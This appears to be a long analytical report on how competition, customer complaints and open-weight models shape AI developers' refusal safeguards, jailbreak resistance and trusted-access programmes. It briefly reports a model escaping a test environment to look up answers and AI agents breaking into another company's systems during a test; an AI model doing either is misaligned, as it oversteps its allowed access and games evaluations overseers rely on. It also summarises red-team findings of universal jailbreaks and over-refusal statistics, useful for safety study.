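In the worked example, competition makes refusals more expensive and so doubles the number of successful attacks. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more optimistic result about competition among firms that buy from the same developer. In Tsoy's model, one AI developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as giving a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking.

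The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, the agencies decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b ÷ nᵝ

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b and β describe how expensive accidents are and how quickly more data reduces them. The agencies bear the cost of accidents through lost reputation or fines. The developer bears none, but it can charge more for a safer model.

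Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. It gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not, because the rivals lose them.

Adding competitors can reduce safety, because each agency then sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. Suppose that β = 1, the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and the developer invests little itself. Tsoy's formulas then imply that with two agencies, safety is about 15% above the level that would maximise industry profit. With five agencies, safety is 17% lower than with two, though it is about 53% above the level that would then maximise industry profit. The developer may also invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit the agencies get from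 safer models.

Tsoy's result concerns a different situation from jailbreaks, partly because the competition is mainly between the developer's customers. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that adding rival developers would lower developers' fees but leave safety investment unchanged, as long as switching between developers is costly.

In Tsoy's model, safety training also never makes the AI less useful, so investing in it is like buying a better classifier, which lowers k, rather than choosing a stricter threshold. The cost model suggests that competition also encourages developers to buy better classifiers. Lowering k to 0.000001 saves the developer $18,000 in the original example, but $36,000 when competition has made refusals four times as costly. A developer that buys the better classifier because of competition cuts its false positives from 1% to 0.05% and its misses from 1% to 0.2%. Competition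 can therefore reduce jailbreaks if it leads to better classifiers, even though it loosens the threshold for any given classifier.

The third difference is whose harm counts. Tsoy's idea of safety includes refusing to help with misconduct, so it could cover jailbreaks, but an accident affects decisions only if it costs the companies money. The main measure of welfare adds profits to buyers' benefits and leaves out harm from accidents. Another appendix subtracts harm to consumers, but not to anyone else, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The agencies could therefore invest more in safety than is best for their industry, but still far less than would be best for the victims of a cyberattack.

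Tsoy also considers making the developer pay for accidents. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on. New liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it can lower investment if most are unavoidable, because it makes the business less profitable.

### Racing to build the best model

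Models of races between AI developers give less reason for optimism, because being careful slows a developer down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a well-known 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, each company can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The more safety the winner gave up, the more likely it is to cause a disaster.

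*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they devote less of it to safety and more to speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though the technology they hope to build has a negative expected value for them.

Falling behind may add to the pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A developer that is losing customers has a similar reason to loosen its safeguards, though the participants were not running companies.

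Companies have some reason to hold back if a disaster would ruin them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high enough. The threat of jailbreaks gives developers less reason to hold back than such a disaster would, because an attack can ruin its victims and leave the developer almost unharmed.

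Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that companies go too fast both because each wants to win and because each bears only part of the danger it adds. With illustrative numbers, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, whereas a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. The desire to win explains 65% of the resulting difference in risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%, averaging over which of the two causes is removed first. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

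A common rule could help with refusals for the same reason. If every developer had to block the same requests, a customer whose harmless request was refused would have less to gain by switching, so each developer would lose less money from refusals. But Gan's common limit maximises the companies' joint payoff without counting losses to everyone else. A refusal rule chosen the same way might move developers from 0.5% false positives back to 1% in the worked example. They would have no financial reason to agree on 10% unless they had to pay for the harm to outsiders.

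## Have customers and competitors made developers loosen their safeguards?

A developer that loses customers over refusals has a financial reason to loosen its safeguards. Since 2024, developers have announced several reductions in refusals, but they have also launched models with much tighter limits than before. To blame customers or competitors for a change, we need some evidence that they influenced it. A fall in refusals is worrying only if jailbreaks also became easier.

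### Fewer refusals in Claude 3 and ChatGPT

Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in November 2023, often refused harmless requests. In one case it declined, on ethical grounds, to help outline a science fiction novel. Anthropic built tests from such cases using feedback from customers and users, and in March 2024 it advertised fewer refusals as an improvement in Claude 3. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*, Claude 2.1 refused 35.1% of the roughly 200 harmless prompts in a test called XSTest, while Claude 3 Opus refused 9%.

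Complaints clearly contributed to this change. It is less clear whether jailbreak resistance fell. Anthropic also compared the models on toxic messages from WildChat and concluded that Claude 3 was better at recognising real harm. But those messages came from ordinary chatbot use, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the models resist deliberate jailbreaks.

In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that defines how its models should behave. OpenAI now encouraged them to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and treated no idea as off limits in itself, but still barred them from giving detailed instructions for building a bomb. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes the changes to outside feedback, OpenAI's own research and experience with real users. OpenAI had also asked about 1,000 people to review the models' behaviour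 and its proposed rules, and made some of the edits in response.

OpenAI did not mention competitors, though a company would have little reason to do so. The revision mainly affected subjects where an answer might offend someone. Answering more of those questions doesn't necessarily make it easier to get help with a weapon.

### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's biology update for Fable 5 is a harder case, because biology includes some of the most dangerous requests a model can get. The model launched in June 2026 with nearly all biology requests blocked. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, drawing on comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content and dual-use research.

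Anthropic released the update on 7 August. It cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help doctors more with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update may therefore have helped nurses much more than virologists.

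The reduction came partly from a better classifier and partly from a decision to allow more. The launch version blocked the exam question about giraffes mostly because Anthropic had chosen to block almost the whole subject, so Anthropic could allow that question just by changing the rules. But to allow it and still block questions about dangerous viruses, the classifier has to distinguish between them, and Anthropic reports that the new one is better at this.

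Anthropic's diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving into the former safety margin. Narrowing the margin lowers jailbreak resistance unless the classifier has improved enough to compensate. A classifier that blocked nearly all medical questions would have blocked a question about a toxin disguised as a medical student's homework, but the new classifier has to distinguish that question from real homework.

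Anthropic could separate the two effects by running both classifiers on the same jailbreaks, setting the new one's threshold so that it stops as many attacks as the old one, and then counting the fallbacks. If fallbacks were 60% lower at that setting, the better classifier would account for 60 of the 85 percentage points, and accepting more successful attacks would account for the other 25. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include this comparison.

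Complaints probably affected the timing of the update more than its direction. Anthropic had admitted at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal, and it presents the broad classifier as a temporary measure. Commercial pressure may even have made the launch version stricter, because a company can release a model sooner by blocking a whole subject that it can't yet filter precisely.

### The dispute over data retention

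Customers' influence is much clearer in a dispute over monitoring. Many businesses had zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic discarded their prompts and the model's answers after analysing them. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping this data for 30 days. The rule overrode existing agreements, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

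Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. Software can't connect these sessions if it deletes each exchange immediately after checking it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that stolen login details cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time. The article also observes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without explaining why it should be 30 days.

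Companies in regulated industries generally accepted the security argument, but many still found the model hard to use. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so Anthropic's staff could not simply read a suspicious conversation to check it.

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including all the US banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so nobody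 at Anthropic has to read the data.

Anthropic presented the next version of the model as a response to customer feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards" in its launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*. Competition may also have played a part, since The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

The new system keeps the same classifiers and continues the monitoring, so it should not make any single jailbreak easier. But customers review the warnings themselves under this system, so its effect on detection depends on who the attacker is. A bank has strong reason to act on a warning if a criminal has stolen its login details, but a company whose own managers are misusing the model has much less. Such a company is not a typical customer, though, because the firms that asked for the system are mostly large and heavily regulated.

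Anthropic made a larger concession in the interim. It planned to phase in the new system from the autumn, and until then it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic says it needs stored data to detect the most sophisticated misuse, so it accepted weaker detection for these customers, possibly for months, to let them use the models. Other businesses stayed under the standard rules, which Anthropic also applies to the later Fable 5.2.

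### Launches with tighter limits

Complaints have often failed to make developers loosen their safeguards. In April 2026 SC Media reported a surge of complaints about Opus 4.7, whose updated classifier had flagged ordinary software discussions, structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports that month. Early in the year, Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise* had described Anthropic as relaxing some of its more cautious safeguards "to stay competitive". Yet in June the company launched Fable 5 with far stricter classifiers than any earlier Claude model had.

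The backlash over Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development led Anthropic to disclose the limits but not to loosen them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the company's reasons for keeping them. Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode America's lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. Its terms of service also forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models, a restriction it called standard across the industry. In this case, competition gave Anthropic a reason to refuse more, because a customer asking for help might be a rival.

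OpenAI tightened its limits too. On the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, OpenAI announced that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

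These launches show that developers will sometimes accept more over-refusal despite the complaints. They are weaker evidence that commercial pressure had no effect. The new models could cause more harm than the old ones, so a developer could tighten its safeguards and still leave more risk than before. Without competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI might have tightened their safeguards further or waited longer to launch. By September OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. The government had suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak, and AI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

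The trend also depends on which versions we compare. Fable 5 launched with tighter limits than its predecessors, which makes Anthropic look stricter over time. But Anthropic loosened the model's biology limits within two months, and when Fable 5.1 came out a month later, it reported 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. These later changes make Anthropic look more permissive. Complaints are most likely to influence a developer in the months after a launch, when it has seen which harmless requests its safeguards block.

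### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reduced what its model could do instead of making it refuse more. Its Kimi models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run or modify them. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks, but kept general coding tasks.

Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot measured the effect. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

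| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without the cuts, its score would have been about 57 points higher than K3's, and the cuts reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points.

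Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026). The company said its released model met this standard because it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But the standard would let Moonshot release a model that is better at hacking if other companies released such models first.

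Moonshot gave up some ability that security customers might have paid for, which counts against the idea that competition always makes developers loosen their safeguards. The loss was probably small, since K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Moonshot also had to consider the authorities. Baptista reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. K3 had already attracted scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test environment and looked up the answers online.

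Removing knowledge from a model resists jailbreaks better than training it to refuse, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. But if the model is open-weight, someone with suitable data can train it to hack again. A model that already solves 81% of the tasks would not need much more training to be dangerous.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

Customers tired of refusals can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards by retraining it or altering the parts that produce refusals. This alternative, which economists call an outside option, limits how strict a developer can be without losing customers.

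Suppose that, after paying for it, a customer values an answer from the seller's best model at V, an answer from the fallback model at B, and an answer from an open-weight model at W. If the seller's safeguards block a share F of the customer's requests, the customer will stay as long as

(1 − F)V + FB ≥ W

When the open-weight model is worth less than the best model but more than the fallback, this gives

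F ≤ (V − W) ÷ (V − B)

Let V be 1 and W be 0.8. If a blocked request gets no answer, B is 0 and the customer will tolerate a block rate of up to 20%. With a fallback worth 0.7, the limit rises to about 67%. If the open-weight model then improves to 0.9, the limit falls to 10% without the fallback and 33% with it. A developer can therefore be much stricter if it offers a good fallback, but less so as open-weight models improve.

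Many customers can also keep using the seller's model and send only their blocked requests to the open-weight model. The seller then keeps most of their business, so it is under less pressure to loosen its safeguards. The most pressure will come from customers such as security firms, because the safeguards block so much of their work.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that, in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Customers are also interested in open-weight models. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 that month, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's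 *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Nothing suggests that these customers were mainly trying to avoid refusals, since K3 was also very capable and anyone would soon be able to run and modify it.

For an attacker, an open-weight model is less capable but also less likely to refuse. The institute and its American counterpart tested K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models, tested with their safeguards off, completed 28.5. In 41 exploit tasks, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

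If closed developers loosened their limits to match K3's, attackers would gain access to the more capable models. Strict limits are therefore most useful for abilities that open-weight models still lack. But the limits may not stay useful for long. SC Media reported that in June Anthropic expected that other companies could release models in Fable 5's class with fewer protections within six to 12 months.

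So far there is little evidence that open-weight models have forced closed developers to loosen their limits. Anthropic released its biology update less than two weeks after the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing K3's weights, but Anthropic had been working on the update for several weeks. OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity safeguards a few weeks later, even though customers had more alternatives than ever.

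### Which limits have loosened

Developers have loosened their limits most on fiction, political questions and everyday health, where a mistake would usually do little damage. User feedback contributed to the changes on fiction and politics, and probably sped up the change on health. In cybersecurity, Anthropic has reduced false positives since Fable 5's launch, while OpenAI made Astra much harder to jailbreak than Sol. For professional work in virology and toxicology, Fable 5 was still stricter after the August update than earlier Claude models had been, even though scientists had complained since the day after the model's launch.

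The customer's size seems to matter as well as the type of harm. Banks and other large companies got a new data policy within 12 weeks, and some got their old terms back in the meantime. They could refuse to buy the model, or work with Anthropic on a solution that kept most of the monitoring. An individual biologist has little bargaining power, and Anthropic can't answer more questions about dangerous viruses without giving up some protection.

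Developers have not loosened their safeguards against the most dangerous requests, but governments were watching closely during this period and the best open-weight models were still months behind. A rival with an equally capable model and few safeguards would put more pressure on developers to loosen theirs, and some developers' safety frameworks already allow them to relax their requirements in that case.

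## Can different customers be given different limits?

A request for help breaking into a hospital's network is less ambiguous if the developer knows it comes from the hospital's own security team. The developer can then help the team and still refuse everyone else.

Suppose 10,000 strangers and 10,000 verified security professionals each ask a model to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. If one stranger in 10 is an attacker, refusing the strangers stops 1,000 attacks and blocks 9,000 harmless requests, or nine for each attack. If one professional in 1,000 is an attacker, refusing the professionals blocks 999 harmless requests for each attack stopped. A developer willing to refuse up to 100 harmless requests per attack should refuse the strangers and help the professionals, even if all 20,000 messages are identical. If it had to treat everyone alike, it would refuse them all,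 because that would block only about 19 harmless requests per attack stopped. Separating the groups lets it answer 9,990 more harmless requests but also allows 10 more attacks.

Checking identities is slow, so developers also use methods that work on customers they know nothing about.

### Fallback to a weaker model

With a fallback, a weaker model answers any request that triggers a classifier. An attacker then gets only as much help as that model can give, while a customer with a harmless question usually still gets a usable answer. This works best when the weaker model is good enough for the customer's task but not for the attack.

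Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how the Claude apps handle flagged requests. Cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Both models have their own safeguards and may also refuse. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, but the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

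The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can cause a block. Users who would rather reword a blocked request can turn off the fallback, and the conversation will pause instead.

Anthropic sells the same model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, so their test results give a rough idea of the loss in quality. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 handling the tasks that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged. Some of that gap could be due to chance.

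The customer pays for the weaker model's answer at that model's rates. Anthropic gives a credit for the extra cost of having a second model read the conversation from the start.

### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including those about biology, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Attackers could otherwise keep rewording blocked requests for free.

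Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. The paid attackers who tested Cunningham and colleagues' final classifier found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. That many blocked 2,000-token requests would cost about $4,000, which might put off a hobbyist but which a government would hardly notice. Attacks that use very long prompts would cost much more.

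Wrongly blocked customers also pay the charge. A biologist with the fallback switched on pays for the blocked request and then for Opus's answer. Anthropic charges only where it measures the fewest false positives, but it also blocks much professional biology on purpose. If it doesn't count those blocks as false positives, legitimate researchers may pay the charge more often than its measurements suggest. Attackers still pay nothing for blocked requests in cybersecurity, where the charge doesn't apply.

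### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its general models "block most cyber work". OpenAI acknowledged something similar about Astra before its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Both companies offer looser limits to defenders they have vetted.

In August 2026, OpenAI divided its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers, which are described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards that block cybersecurity requests but leaves the refusals trained into the model. Daybreak Red adds models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI still monitors customers in both tiers and forbids the most dangerous kinds of help.

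OpenAI measured how much Blue changes what GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra will do. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. In red-teaming, a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

| Tasks completed | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
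| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. The standard safeguards therefore caused most of the failures in the table, and testing Astra with those safeguards on would greatly underestimate its usefulness to an approved defender.

In a separate test, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of what OpenAI's system card calls "arbitrary cyber requests". When OpenAI introduced the test in August, it described these as requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. Blue therefore allows a middle range of security work, and customers who need the most dangerous techniques have to qualify for Red.

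Blue customers can't yet get Astra's higher scores, because OpenAI currently reduces refusals on Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red customers. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduction to Blue customers. Until then, they can use either model with its standard safeguards or switch to a less capable one, such as GPT-6 Sol.

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers and also covers the Mythos models. The rules for each tier are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

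| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of power grids or flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

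Anthropic attributes the delays in the middle tier to high demand. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. Every tier forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data. Approved customers may still get some mistaken refusals.

The companies pay for the reviews, and applicants mainly have to supply time and security equipment. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier version of the rules, describes the programme as free, though members need a paid Claude plan or account. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must provide evidence such as a security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year, and it needs background checks and company-controlled devices. Large banks probably have most of this already, but a small firm might have to buy it.

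Enrolment figures are scarce. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. That was the planned size, and actual enrolment may differ.

### Trusted access for biology

Access to looser limits is narrower for biology. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Only organisations can apply for the looser limits, which still prohibit help with weapons.

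OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires that the research fit the institution's mission and that the institution name someone to watch for misuse by its own staff. The institution must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the rules, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this.

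This last condition gives a laboratory a strong reason to supervise its staff. But it also means OpenAI would lose less from a successful attack, which gives the company less reason to prevent one. And if an attack caused a pandemic, the laboratory could pay for far too little of the damage.

OpenAI offers its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a separate programme. It covers the cost of access for selected developers of defences against biological threats, as its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains.

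Anthropic developed its biology programme with the US government. By late August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. When it launched Mythos 5.1 shortly afterwards, it expected to widen enrolment soon.

### Stricter limits for suspicious accounts

Developers can also start with ordinary limits and tighten them for accounts that behave suspiciously. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. It can then monitor the account, ban it, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or stop giving the account advanced biology and cybersecurity help.

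It can also switch on Astra's stricter refusal boundary. In cybersecurity, this makes the model refuse most of the dual-use work it would normally do. For biology, OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.977 out of 1 with the stricter boundary but no over-refusal score, so we can't tell how much harmless work the model would refuse to do for a wrongly flagged biologist.

Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user's requests. OpenAI can then restrict one user of a tutoring app, for example, without cutting off a whole school.

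These limits require no paperwork, so honest customers are unaffected unless OpenAI flags them by mistake. Security researchers are likely to be flagged this way because their job involves repeatedly testing exploits. Attackers can also abandon a restricted account and open another. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. The ordinary limits therefore have to be strict enough to constrain an attacker with a new account, or the extra restrictions will achieve little.

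### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Approved accounts are more valuable to thieves than ordinary accounts. In the example at the start of this section, the developer should help the professionals because only one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker. If thieves and dishonest employees raised that share to one in 50, refusing the group would block only 49 harmless requests for each attack stopped, and the developer should apply the same limits to trusted customers as to strangers.

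OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. OpenAI says individuals had to protect their accounts with a physical security key by 1 October 2026 to keep Daybreak access. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys even in its lowest tier, because anyone who copies such a key can use it until it expires or the owner notices.

These measures work against thieves but do little about an employee who already has a key. Background checks, limits on the number of users and a rule against sharing access reduce that risk. A security firm that wants to use Anthropic's programme for its clients needs separate approval, and the clients may not send requests to the model themselves. Monitoring is the last defence against an insider, but it has to distinguish misuse from legitimate work that looks much like an attack.

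### Small defenders and foreign researchers

Independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier at either company, but the higher tiers are generally open only to organisations. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has existed for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work, so a tester who works alone doesn't qualify, however skilled. Criminals can avoid these checks by using an open-weight model.

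Anthropic offers small defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs, and would soon appear in other companies' security tools. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. These measures should help a small website's owner much more than a freelance tester, who needs to try out attacks as well as receive a list of repairs.

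Researchers outside the United States have had fewer options. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of US organisations at its launch, though Anthropic was working with the government to add foreign organisations. GPT-Rosalind's academic programme accepts laboratories at US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

In the forum post *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a scientist complained that OpenAI's tools often blocked even debugging and summaries of results. The scientist thought trusted access was available only in the US, or at least hard for an individual to get. OpenAI's application form for biology lists no nationality rule but excludes individuals, so a researcher at a foreign university would have to persuade the university to apply and accept the legal terms.

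### Privacy and the power to decide

Verification requires customers to give up some privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Members must also let Anthropic keep their data, unless they have an exemption such as the one it gave large customers while it built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This is awkward for professional testers, because their conversations may describe flaws that their clients haven't fixed yet, and a leak could help the attackers the programme is meant to keep out.

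The developer also decides who counts as legitimate. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's biology access without a refund, "in its sole discretion". Anthropic claims similar discretion over its cybersecurity programme when it sees activity that breaks its policies. It lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it also judges the new applications.

In the companies' defence, they have to act quickly when they see signs of an attack, and governments may punish them if they don't. Anthropic also relies partly on evidence that others control, such as professional certificates and public records of flaws a firm has found. That makes its decisions less arbitrary and gives applicants a standard to aim for.

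Anthropic sells its own security product and also decides which security firms may use its strongest models. It could favour firms that don't compete with it. Nothing suggests that it has, but a rejected competitor would struggle to tell whether Anthropic was worried about misuse or about losing business.

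## What jailbreak resistance do developers accept at release?

Developers don't expect to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic wrote when it launched Fable 5 that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI also expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and wants finding one to take considerable time and effort.

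In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer getting past one layer of safeguards. It believes an attacker would need repeated help as problems come up, giving OpenAI several chances to interrupt the work with refusals, blocks and bans.

Neither company sets a numerical target, such as the minimum hours an expert should need to jailbreak a model. We therefore have to infer the level they accept from what they knew when they released each model.

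### What testers had found before each launch

The table lists four releases in order. All the jailbreaks in it concern cybersecurity.

| Model | What outside testers had found | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work | OpenAI had updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version |
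| Claude Fable 5 | A bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but the institute made progress towards one | Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one |
| GPT-5.6 | The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours | OpenAI had worked to fix the reported ones, and the institute expected to find more |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI had acted on others that its own searches found |

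The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI gave the institute, including in longer tasks where the model acts over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked all the serious jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and confirmed.

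GPT-5.5 would have been useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. In the institute's tests, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the institute's testers could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. A criminal with only a customer's access would probably need longer to find jailbreaks. But the jailbreaks the testers found appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact, and some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits.

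OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. When the safeguards weren't blocking anything, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further work. That last result applies only to this attack, and the institute expected jailbreaks similar to its own.

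OpenAI released two models after experts had shown they could find a universal jailbreak within hours. It tried to fix the jailbreaks it knew about, but had no evidence that the next one would take much longer to find.

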